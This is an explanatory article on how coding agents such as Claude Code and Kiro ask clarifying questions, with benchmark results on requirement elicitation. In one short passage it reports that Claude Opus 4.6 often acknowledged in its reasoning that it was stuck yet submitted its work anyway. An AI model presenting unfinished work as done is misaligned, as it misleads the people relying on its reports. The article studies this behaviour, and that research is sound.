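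Amazon acknowledges that the analysis most needs to improve in handling unwritten knowledge of this kind. Without it, the solver can also raise problems that could never happen, such as a second refund of the same payment, and these try the user's patience. For now, Kiro samples background facts from a language model several times and keeps those that appear often enough. This should work for facts about refunds, which are much the same everywhere, but the model is unlikely to produce a ninety-day rule used by one invoicing firm.

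## Claude Code: plan mode and the open-ended interview

In Claude Code, the model decides whether to ask anything, what to ask and when to stop. Claude Code has no checklist of possible gaps like Spec Kit's and doesn't divide requirements, design and tasks into separate files as Kiro does. Users can encourage it to ask questions by switching on plan mode or by telling it to interview them until it has enough for a spec. In both cases it asks through the same tool, which shows multiple-choice questions on the screen.

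### What plan mode changes

A user enters plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab or by starting a message with `/plan`. Claude then reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan without editing the source code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and let Claude work with few interruptions, approve it and check each edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before Claude continues.

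In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined how Claude Code implements plan mode and found that it was mostly a short prompt, which Claude Code adds to the conversation and reinforces with reminders. The plan is an ordinary text file in one of Claude Code's own folders, and the agent seems to write it with the same tool it uses to edit code. When the plan is finished, the agent leaves plan mode by calling another tool, which reads the plan from the file and brings up the approval screen.

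The added prompt sets out four phases. The agent reads code and asks the user questions, designs an approach, checks the design against the request and clarifies any remaining questions with the user, and finally writes the plan.

In the last phase, the agent is instructed to include only its recommended approach and to keep the plan short enough to scan quickly. This saves the reader time, but it leaves out the alternatives the agent rejected. For the invoicing firm's export, the plan might include the line "write all rows of the contacts table to a CSV file". The product manager wouldn't know from this whether the agent had considered leaving out deleted contacts.

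Ronacher had expected plan mode to make the agent's tools read-only. In the version he examined, the editing tools were still there, and he could find nothing but instructions holding the agent back. Anthropic's current documentation describes a firmer barrier: Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made a setting called "bypass permissions" available. Ronacher normally gives the agent every permission, so he may have been looking at the exception, or Anthropic may have tightened the mode since. By the current documentation, this is what holds each part of plan mode in place:

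| Part of plan mode | Ordinary session | Session with bypass permissions available |
|---|---|---|
| No edits to source code before approval | Claude Code blocks them | Instruction to the model |
| No risky commands while planning | A second model or the user reviews commands | Instruction to the model, with a few exceptions |
| Questions about requirements | Instruction to the model | Instruction to the model |
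| A clear and complete plan | Instruction to the model | Instruction to the model |

Plan mode is much better at preventing unwanted file changes than at ensuring that the agent understands the requirements. An agent could read three files, ask no questions and present a plan within a minute, and Claude Code would not stop it.

The wording may have changed too. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), published in July 2026, is a conversation with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code at Anthropic. They said they had cut the main system prompt by 80% for the newest models, partly because long lists of rules and examples had been constraining those models. Different models now get different prompts.

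Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex also have planning modes, but not every toolmaker thinks planning needs its own mode. Ronacher mentions that the coding agent pi had none and that another, Amp, was removing its version. In the blurb for South Park Commons' *How to Get the Most Out of Claude Code*, an interview with Shihipar, the hosts write that his team "killed Plan Mode", although Anthropic still documents it. Ronacher has the agent write down its clarifying questions, then answers them in a text editor, where he has more room to write than in a menu. He goes through several rounds until he is fairly happy with the result.

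### One question and its answer

Claude Code asks users questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it when a task has several valid approaches and it needs more direction, especially in plan mode. The program then pauses until the user replies. No permission setting lets it skip this wait, even one that lets it edit and delete files freely.

Each call contains one to four questions, and each question has two to four options. The agent can let the user pick several options at once. Here is an invented question for the export, as the agent would pass it to the tool:

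```json
{
  "questions": [
    {
      "question": "Which records should the export contain?",
      "header": "Records",
      "options": [
        { "label": "Invoices", "description": "Every invoice the shop has issued" },
        { "label": "Contacts", "description": "The shop's list of clients" },
        { "label": "Staff notes", "description": "Notes that staff keep on clients" }
      ],
      "multiSelect": true
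    }
  ]
}
```

The header is a short label for the screen, and `multiSelect` allows more than one choice. The product manager ignores the options and types a reply in the "Other" field. The tool returns it to the agent together with the original question:

```json
{
  "answers": {
    "Which records should the export contain?": "Invoices and contacts. Not the notes, staff write private things in there."
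  }
}
```

If the product manager had ticked two boxes instead, the agent would have received only "Invoices, Contacts", without the reason for leaving out the notes, as in the Spec Kit example. Neither reply makes clear whether "Contacts" includes deleted contacts.

Developers who build their own products on Claude's agent software have to display the questions themselves. Anthropic advises them to add the "Other" field because the model's options won't always cover what people want. They can also have Claude attach a visual mock-up to each option, which helps with page layouts and colour schemes. If they restrict the agent to a list of tools that doesn't include AskUserQuestion, it can't ask clarifying questions.

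Subagents can't use the tool either. A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts to do part of a job. In the prompt that Ronacher read, plan mode uses subagents to explore the code and draft the design. If a subagent finds, for example, that the contacts table has a column for the date of deletion, it can mention the column in its report to the main agent, which may then ask the user about it. But the subagent can also decide for itself how to treat deleted contacts and put that in the design, in which case the main agent might never notice that there was anything to ask.

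In Very Good Ventures' *Stop Guessing, Start Asking* (2026), Jorge Coca, an engineering executive who recommends the tool, says he finds the menu constraining when he is still exploring half-formed ideas and would rather talk freely. He also complains about questions on trivial matters, such as whether to name a variable `userId` or `user_id`.

### An interview that the user starts

The tool works outside plan mode too, and at the end of December 2025 Shihipar posted a prompt that uses it for a full requirements interview. Other developers copied it almost at once. abodacs (2025), in *Claude Code Interview command by Thariq*, saved a version on 29 December, and *Spec Interview Plugin* (2026) describes an add-on built around the same idea. The procedure has five steps:

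1. The user writes a minimal spec in a file. One sentence is enough.
2. The user tells Claude to read the file and interview them in detail about the technical implementation, the user interface, their concerns and the trade-offs.
3. Claude asks questions, a few at a time, and continues until it judges the interview complete.
4. Claude writes the full spec to the file.
5. The user opens a new session and has Claude implement the spec.

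Shihipar's prompt also includes the instruction "make sure the questions are not obvious". This should discourage the agent from asking about things it could guess, such as whether a spreadsheet export should be in CSV. But an agent that followed the instruction literally might also leave out obvious questions whose answers it can't guess, such as who may export the data.

VelvetShark's *Stop prompting Claude Code let it interview you* gives the example of a one-sentence request for a command-line tool to save and search bookmarks. Claude asked, among other things, what to do about stale links, what the search should cover and how to handle duplicates. The request didn't address any of these, though all three matter to anyone who uses such a tool for more than a month.

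The invoicing firm could benefit from this format. An agent that has read the database structure and has no limit on questions might ask, as its ninth question, whether the file should include contacts that a shop deleted in the past ninety days. Spec Kit's agent would have stopped after five questions. The open-ended agent may still not ask about deleted contacts, because the same model that may overlook the problem also decides when the interview is complete.

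The quality of these interviews seems to depend heavily on the model. According to notes on his talk *Thariq Shihipar - Building Claude Code at Anthropic*, Shihipar found them less good with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then "incredible" with Opus 4.5. This is one employee's impression of his company's product, but Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so a developer who found the questions useless in 2025 may have reason to try again.

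Anthropic's best-practices guide for Claude Code now recommends the interview for larger features. It also advises users to skip planning if they could describe the diff (the set of changed lines) in one sentence. As with Spec Kit's shorter path, the product manager could easily misapply this rule, because the request fits in one sentence but the diff would involve permissions, a background job, an e-mail and several database queries.

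By July 2026, Shihipar was recommending a more selective interview. His sample prompt in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) has Claude ask one question at a time about anything ambiguous, prioritizing questions whose answers would change the architecture. This spares the user a long list of small questions and makes sense where a wrong guess would mean rebuilding much of the program. It is less useful for catching the deleted contacts. Leaving them out takes one extra condition in a database query and doesn't change the architecture, so Claude would ask about them late or not at all.

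Shihipar doesn't expect interviews to find everything. He recommends prototypes and brainstorming for criteria that people recognise only when they see them, and does both before the interview. He also uses what he calls a "blind spot pass", in which he asks Claude to explain what he doesn't know about an unfamiliar part of the code. The product manager could ask for one on how the firm stores client data, and might learn about the ninety-day rule before answering any interview questions.

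Some developers call a long, insistent interview of this kind "grilling". *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a research system for building operating systems, takes the idea of drawing up a spec with the developer much further. A specification agent uses the developer's input and an analysis of the code to write a plan and a specification. The plan sets out goals, non-goals, the parts of the code that the agents may touch and signs of success. The specification describes the behaviour that the new code must preserve. Other agents write the code, review it and revise both code and specification when tests expose a mismatch.

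On a small sample of 11 bug-fixing tasks from the Linux kernel, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex with GPT-5.5. We can't tell how much the developer's input contributed, because the system also includes a knowledge base on operating systems, a test environment and separate review agents.

### Why the coding happens in a new session

The fifth step is needed because of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic warns in its guide that a model's performance falls as the window fills. By the end of a long interview, the window holds dozens of questions with all their options, the files Claude has read and ideas the user has rejected. A new session starts with the finished spec and little else. VelvetShark adds that Claude can't carry over any biases from the interview. For the same reason, an optional setting in plan mode lets users clear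 the planning conversation when they approve the plan.

Starting a new session loses whatever the agent didn't write down. Suppose the spec for the export contains the line "The file never contains staff notes", without the reason. The new session then finds a "reminder" field on each invoice, where staff also write private remarks about late payers. An agent that remembered the interview might have left the field out or asked about it. The new one has only the rule about notes, and may not apply it to a field with a different name.

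Anthropic therefore recommends self-contained specs that name the files and interfaces involved, state what is out of scope and end with a check that the whole feature works. Recording the reason for each decision would also help. The product manager should read the spec before opening the new session, because mistakes take more work to fix after that.

The new session will still run into choices that nobody foresaw, so Shihipar has the agent keep a file of implementation notes. When an unexpected case forces the agent off the plan, it takes the conservative option, records the deviation and carries on without asking. This approach depends on somebody reading the notes.

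### Forty questions, and the rework they may save

When Shihipar posted his prompt, he wrote that Claude might ask him more than 40 questions for a big feature, and that he got a much more detailed spec and a sense of control over it. VelvetShark describes interviews of 10, 20 and sometimes more than 40 questions. At four questions per call, 40 questions take at least ten rounds of menus. In his talk, Shihipar said he spends about half an hour on a spec, after which Claude can work alone on a longer task.

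These are anecdotes from people who like the method. Coca plausibly claims that developers do less refactoring later if Claude asks about the structure of an app before writing it. He also values the questions about awkward cases, such as a network request that succeeds but returns garbled data. But neither he nor the others built the same feature with and without an interview, or counted the hours they saved. Users are also likely to tire of answering forty questions, and a long spec can make them feel in control even if half of its lines are recommendations they accepted without much thought.

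### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs of ordinary use by real people, covering 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. It examined each turn, which is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping. A Claude model did the classifying because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions themselves.

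On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

Anthropic also grouped the reasons why Claude stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

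| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% in the third row are plainly about requirements. Some choices between approaches will be too, if the approaches differ in what the user gets, but a choice between two software libraries usually isn't. Claude's requests for passwords or test results aren't about what the software should do.

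Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and changed the requirements mid-task in only 5%. A good question beforehand might have prevented some of the interruptions for missing context or corrections.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and objected after it had finished even more often. Anthropic's 16.4% is higher partly because it covers only the hardest tasks. The two studies also differ on whether Claude asks more often than users interrupt, which is harder to explain. They covered different groups of users and may have used different definitions of a question. Anthropic's sample is far larger, but the company is reporting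 on its own product.

Neither rate measures the quality of the questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. In the conversation that Willison published, Wu gave an example of a stop that users hate, in which Claude reports that it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue. Frequent stops of this kind would raise an agent's rate of questions far more than a single useful question about deleted contacts would.

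The rates have probably changed as well. Anthropic's data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for permission before most actions by default. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that most paying customers would start in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions and the user no longer has to approve each one (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic notes that auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or saved instructions explicitly rely on them. Shihipar's interview prompt relies on such questions, so it should still work.

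Where auto mode is available, the first option on plan mode's approval screen accepts the plan and turns on auto mode. If the product manager picks that option and Claude discovers the deletion dates while writing the export, Claude will probably decide for itself what to do with them.

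## Which requirements agents ask about and which they miss

Logs show how often an agent stops to ask, but to find out whether it asks about the right things, researchers need a complete list of what the user wants, including everything the first request leaves out. They usually take a detailed description of a program, cut it down to a short request and keep a record of what they removed. A language model then answers the agent's questions, either by playing the user or by looking up stored answers. No person answered the agents' questions in any of the tests in this section.

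Two figures summarise an interview: recall, the share of the hidden requirements that the questions bring out, and precision, the share of the questions that bring out at least one hidden requirement. Suppose the invoicing firm's export has ten hidden requirements and the agent asks eight questions. If four questions each bring out a different requirement and the other four bring out none because they are about things like the colour of the button, recall is 40% and precision is 50%.

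- Recall: 4 of 10 requirements, or 40%.
- Precision: 4 of 8 questions, or 50%.

One good question can reveal several requirements. If "Which records should the file contain?" reveals three (include invoices, include contacts, leave out staff notes), recall rises to 60% while precision stays at 50%. Neither measure weights requirements by importance, so the bookkeeper's column order counts as much as the ninety-day rule for deleted contacts.

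### Behaviour and content, but hardly ever appearance

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorts hidden requirements, the ones a user's request leaves out, by kind. Three doctoral students listed everything required by each of 101 website descriptions from an existing benchmark, then wrote a short request for each website that kept the main functions and left out the details. This produced 632 hidden requirements, about six per website. They concern interaction (what users can do and how the site responds), content (what information the site shows) or style (layout and appearance).

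The model under test asks one question at a time for up to 20 turns and decides when to stop. GPT-5.2 plays the user. If a question touches on a hidden requirement, it answers from the list. If not, it politely replies that it doesn't care, and it never volunteers anything. Seven models from 2025 and early 2026 took the test. These are their results when they asked without first reasoning step by step:

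| Model | Average turns | Recall, all kinds | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

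The models almost never found out what the site should look like. The study doesn't establish why, but it may be that a website works in any colour, so a model looking for things that could go wrong has no reason to ask. This is often the least harmful kind of miss for the user, because wrong colours are obvious in the first draft, while a deleted contact in row 3,000 of an export is hard to spot.

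The results have no separate category for constraints such as privacy rules, retention periods or limits on volume, so we can't tell from them how often agents ask about the kind of rule that would cause the invoicing firm the most trouble.

The recall figures also need caution because they don't fit the precision figures in the same paper. About half of Claude Opus 4.5's exploratory questions reportedly brought out a hidden requirement. With roughly six questions per interview, that would be about three requirements out of six, yet the reported recall is 8%. The paper's totals for questions asked are also far lower than its averages per interview imply, so the two sets of results may cover different numbers of interviews. True recall may be higher than the table shows, but the gap between style and the other kinds of requirement is wide enough that it would probably remain.

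### Missing rules are harder to notice than missing units

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses finer categories on much smaller programs. The researchers deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems and wrote the question that would recover each piece. When a model asks a matching question, it gets the deleted text. Any other question gets a standard reply that nothing is ambiguous there.

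Three of the five models in this comparison always asked about missing numerical precision, and asked about missing units in two-thirds of cases. No model asked more than about 17% of the time when the problem failed to explain what belonged to a collection, or more than 12.5% when it left out a comparison rule, such as how to break a tie. These round fractions suggest that some categories had only a few examples. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent working on the export is likely to miss the deleted contacts, because finding them requires asking what "all contacts" includes.

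Fang and colleagues also scored how early the useful questions came. A useful question in position *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 point for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. They divide the total by the highest total possible for that number of questions. DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest, with 0.30 out of 1. But a model that asks one useful question and stops gets a perfect 1, even if two gaps remain. A separate score for the number of rounds corrects for this, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest on that too, with 0.50.

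### Agents have to look before they can ask

Most of these tests put the gaps in the opening request. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) places many of them where an agent finds them only while working. Half of its 300 tasks are changes to real software projects and half are database queries. Each lacks three to five pieces of necessary information or contains ambiguous or contradictory statements. The agent can ask questions at any time. A language model compares each question with the stored gaps and returns either the matching answer or "irrelevant question".

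The results for four models from early 2026 were:

| Model | Recall, databases | Precision, databases | Recall, software | Precision, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

Trinh and colleagues combine the two figures into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For the invented interview with eight questions, this gives 0.44. An agent can't raise the score much by asking about everything. If it asks fifty questions and finds 80% of the gaps at a precision of 8%, it scores under 0.15.

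The models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the information, but 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. The drop is steep because a task fails if the agent misses even one detail. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four missing details finds all four about 13% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it look at the database, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%. This result covers one model and one type of task, but it supports having the agent read the project before it asks questions, as Claude Code's plan mode does. For example, a request to "let customers export their data" gives an agent no reason to ask about deleted contacts until it sees a column of deletion dates in the contacts table.

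### Why requirements go missing

Often the agent doesn't notice that anything is missing. Every task in Fang and colleagues' test had a gap, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, so it asked none in at least 71% of them. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. On the database tasks, it attributed 76% to 88% of the GPT models' reasoning errors to false beliefs, which the models acted on without checking.

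Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested this step separately. They took 500 real bug reports and feature requests, had GPT-4o write a vague version of each, and measured how well agents could tell the complete ones from the vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%, while the other four models did markedly worse. The vague versions contained less code and fewer error messages than naturally vague reports usually do, so real cases may be harder to recognise. Even when they could recognise a vague request, the models mostly didn't ask questions unless they were instructed to interact.

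In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's HiL-Bench failures that the classifier labeled "alignment", the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's low precision on databases partly to overly broad questions. They measured the precision, but the explanation is their interpretation. The test also makes broad questions look worse than they are. If an agent asks "Are there any rules about this data that I should know?", the test's software may well return "irrelevant question", whereas a product manager might mention the ninety-day rule.

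Agents also stop asking questions too early. On problems with two gaps, the best model in Fang and colleagues' test asked about both only 8% of the time. With three gaps, almost no model found them all. Letting models reason at length before replying didn't help. GPT-5 asked 0.7 questions per task when about 1.65 were needed.

Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, found that a finished product, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, ended its interviews early. Their test has 50 software projects, each with 80 multiple-choice design questions, such as how users of a storage service should recover deleted files. A simulated user with one of 48 invented personalities chooses answers beforehand. The agent reads a summary of that user's earlier conversations, interviews the user and then predicts the answers. Gemini CLI got many of the preferences wrong, although it had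 been told to continue unless it was confident about every choice. Claude Code and Cursor's agent tended to ask as many questions as they were allowed, but the extra questions helped little, and some of their specs got worse.

Wang and colleagues propose Buddy, an agent that creates simulated copies of the user from past conversations and asks the real user only when the copies don't settle a question. To keep the interview short, Buddy raises only choices about capabilities that the user's proposal mentions. For the export, this rule would spare the product manager some questions, but it would probably also rule out one about deletion.

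Finally, agents ask for things they could look up. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted how often agents got the simulated user to tell them which files to change, which they could have worked out from the code. This happened in 9% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 12% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 31% with DeepSeek-V2. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched the code for the file names even after the user had provided them. The experiment's instructions required agents to interact with the user, which may have encouraged filler questions. When an agent is limited to five questions, as in Spec Kit, asking for a file name can take the place of a question about a real requirement.

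### Good questions and good specifications

Most of the models above are now at least two generations old. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, on 341 games, small apps and websites. GPT-5.6 Sol also played three kinds of user modelled on real coding sessions: an expert who answers precisely, a vague user who leaves out details, and a user who changes the requirements along the way.

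Precision, the share of questions that were useful, was still low, from 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also depended heavily on who answered. Across the six models, 45% of questions were useful with the expert, 21% with the user who changed the requirements and 18% with the vague user. Chen and colleagues count a question as useful only if the reply settles a requirement, so a sensible question that gets a vague reply is not counted as useful.

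GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest precision but wrote the best specs. Chen and colleagues score each requirement 1 if the spec covers it, 0 if the spec omits it and −1 if the spec contradicts it, then take the average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is presumably due in part to good guessing, since it also wrote the best specs when it couldn't ask anything. It may also have benefited from interviewing a copy of itself. Precision is therefore a poor way to choose an agent. Recall isn't a complete guide either, since in *ICAE-Bench* (2026) GPT-5.5 recovered more hidden constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower overall.

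Chen and colleagues also compared two bare models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the coding agents built around them, Claude Code and Codex. The agents asked a larger share of useful questions but wrote worse specs. With the expert user, Claude Code's specs scored 15% lower than the bare model's, and Codex's scored 24% lower. Chen and colleagues suggest having a bare model write the spec and then giving the spec to a coding agent.

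The answers improved the software. Codex scored 0.27 when it built the websites directly from the short requests, 0.38 when it used specs that GPT-5.6 Sol had written without asking anything, and 0.66 when it used specs written after an interview. But the simulated user was answering from a document that researchers had reconstructed partly from the benchmark's grading material. Each good question therefore gave the agent information about how its work would be marked, which no real product manager could provide.

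Recall figures from different studies are not comparable, even for the same software. Jin and colleagues counted about six hidden requirements in each of 101 websites. Chen and colleagues used the same websites but divided the requirements much more finely and counted 165 per website. Six good questions could therefore cover everything on Jin and colleagues' list but very little of Chen and colleagues'.

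### What a simulated user cannot show

A simulated user is cheap to run, and every agent can interview the same one. It can also resemble people in some ways. Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews that people had given about a salon and a ski resort, and compared what the person and the simulated user revealed at each turn. Agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated user withheld information in 13% of the cases where the person had disclosed something. But it had been told whether each question was relevant, which is a large part of deciding what to disclose.

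Real users also volunteer information, as the product manager did with the private notes. A passive simulated user never does, so these tests may underestimate what an agent would learn from a talkative person. They may overestimate what it would learn from a busy person, who, unlike a simulated user, can get bored or lose track of what they want.

The more basic problem is that these studies set the requirements before the agent asks its first question. *SWE-Clar* keeps the client's requirements fixed on purpose, so that acceptance tests can check the result. Even Chen and colleagues' changeable user works from a finished document, against which they score the spec. Wang and colleagues' simulated users can say that they have no strong preference, but the scoring leaves those questions out.

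Users often haven't decided what they want. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on realistic requests, notes that users may omit the behaviour they want because they are unclear about it themselves. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), a study of how developers use written specs, participants' intentions kept developing while the software was being built. An undecided user needs a different kind of help. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies systems by how they handle what users want, distinguishes offering options to someone who is undecided from filling in details for someone who has a goal.

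For the invoicing firm, a simulated user can test whether an agent asks about deleted contacts, because the product manager would know the answer at once. It can't test the question of who may export, because the product manager had no view on that before reading the options, while a simulated user would have had one from the start.

Scoring agents against a fixed list of requirements can penalize a good question. If the list's writers didn't think of deleted contacts, an agent that asks about them is told that the user doesn't care, and its precision drops.

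## Questions before coding and requirements revealed during it: SWE-Clar and SWE-Interact

An agent that interviews the user before coding relies on the user already being able to say what the software must do. But some people realize what they want only when they see something they don't want. Two benchmarks from 2026 cover these situations, both using a language model to play the user. In SWE-Clar, the agent asks all its questions first and then builds the software alone. In SWE-Interact, the agent starts from a vague request, and the user reveals most of the requirements while reviewing its work.

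### A hundred freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar*, published in October 2026, contains 100 tasks based on freelance jobs posted on Upwork. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The researchers kept only jobs they could reproduce on a local machine and test objectively, which ruled out most design work. GPT-6 Astra then read each client's opening request and conversation with the freelancer, and listed the requirements that mattered for delivery. Two people with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. This produced 512 requirements, about five per task. If a client had changed a requirement during the job, the researchers used the final version.

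Each task has five steps:

1. The coding agent reads the opening request and any files that come with it, then asks the client a question. It has no question budget.
2. The simulated client, which has the complete requirements, drafts a reply. It answers specific questions in full. If the agent asks for everything at once, the client asks which part it wants to discuss first.
3. A supervisor model checks the draft for errors, omissions and details that the agent didn't ask about, and sends it back if necessary. The agent sees only the approved reply.
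4. The agent ends the interview when it thinks it knows enough. The researchers then freeze its context, which consists of the request, the conversation and whatever the agent found in the files.
5. Two separate runs start from copies of this frozen context. In one, the agent writes the software. In the other, it answers written questions about the requirements.

The runs are separate because exam questions reveal information about the requirements. An agent that reads "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" learns that some don't, and could use that in its code.

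The first run gives the implementation score, the percentage of tasks in which the software passes every acceptance test. The second gives the clarification score, for which a judge model compares the agent's answers with reference answers and scores each one 1 if correct, 0.5 if partially correct and 0 if wrong.

GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, the supervisor and the judge. As supervisor, it sent back the client's replies to 561 of 4,418 questions. The revisions corrected about 258 of these replies (46.0%) and made about 16 correct ones wrong (2.9%). Nobody checks a real product manager's answers this way before the agent acts on them.

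GPT-6 Astra had the highest implementation score of the nine models, at 67%. Claude Opus 5 reached 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%, while GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39%. With only 100 tasks, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. One missed requirement fails the whole task, so GPT-6 Astra failed 33 tasks even though it met 88.5% of the individual requirements.

### What the interview was worth

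The researchers ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions: with no questions allowed, with the usual interview, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | Condition | Tasks passed | Individual requirements met | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No questions | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Interview | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
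| GLM-5.3 Flash | No questions | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Interview | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

To see how much of the missing information the interview made up for, divide the gain from the interview by the gain from having everything:

- GPT-5.6 Luna: (49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43/69, or 62.3%.
- GLM-5.3 Flash: (39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 34/66, or 51.5%.

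GPT-5.6 Luna with complete requirements also passed more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did after an interview, 75% to 67%, though the difference is within the margin of error. In the standard test with an interview, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 10 cents per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $5.39. A firm that already has a good written specification may therefore gain little by paying for the strongest model.

The scores without questions are probably too low, because the tests can fail a working program whose interface differs from the one they were written for. Each test depends on how the program starts, what input it accepts and what its reply looks like. The test for the invoicing firm's export, for example, might open the address `/exports` and look for a field called `download_url`. An agent that chose `/export-data` and `link` would fail even if its export was good. *SWE-Clar* partly hides these interface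 details, so the agent has to find them in the supplied files or get them from the client. Its instructions tell it to ask about them.

Some of the gain from 6% to 49% therefore comes from learning names and formats that a real client might have been happy to leave to the agent. The researchers don't separate this from the gain in understanding what the client wants. Since the agents know to ask about interfaces, the part of the gap due to missing interface details may be the easiest to close, and the interview may recover less than 62.3% of the rest. The clarification scores suggest that the agents also learned about behaviour, although the judge took the agreed interface into account too.

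### From the client's reply to working code

The agents ended their interviews too early, having fully uncovered an average of only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These averages leave out interviews with an unusually high or low number of questions. A requirement counts as fully uncovered only if the client has stated every important part of it. For example, if the client says that exports leave out deleted contacts but doesn't mention an exception for contacts with unpaid invoices, the requirement doesn't count.

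Agents can infer some of the rest from the files or guess it sensibly, which is how GPT-6 Astra could still score 87.5% on the questions about requirements.

Of the hidden requirements that the client had completely explained, the agents later described 2.8% to 6.4% wrongly and another 2.4% to 14.9% only in part, even though they could still see the whole conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the most partial answers.

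Agents also failed to implement some requirements they had understood. Depending on the model, agents correctly explained 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements but wrote code that failed the tests for them. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should accept an empty history but report an error if the historical data were malformed. Its code first converted any input into a list, so an empty dictionary, which was malformed, became a valid empty list and the program didn't report an error.

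The opposite happened in another task, where the same model did not specify what a filter should return when nothing matched, but its code correctly returned an empty list. A product manager who questions an agent about the spec before it codes would catch many misunderstandings, but would miss the first of these mistakes and worry needlessly about the second.

By far the largest of these losses comes from requirements that never fully came up. Agents never heard around half or more of the hidden requirements in full, but they wrongly described only a few percent of those they did. Better questions, or more of them, would therefore probably help more than closer attention to the answers. Implementation still limits results, since GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with all the requirements written down.

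### Permission to keep asking made things worse

The standard procedure stops all questions once coding begins. To test whether this hurts, the researchers let the same two models continue asking while they coded. You might expect an improvement, because an agent often discovers what it doesn't know halfway through. Both models did much worse:

| Model | Measure | Questions only before coding | Questions allowed throughout |
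|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Clarification score | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Tasks passed | 39% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Clarification score | 73.2% | 50.9% |

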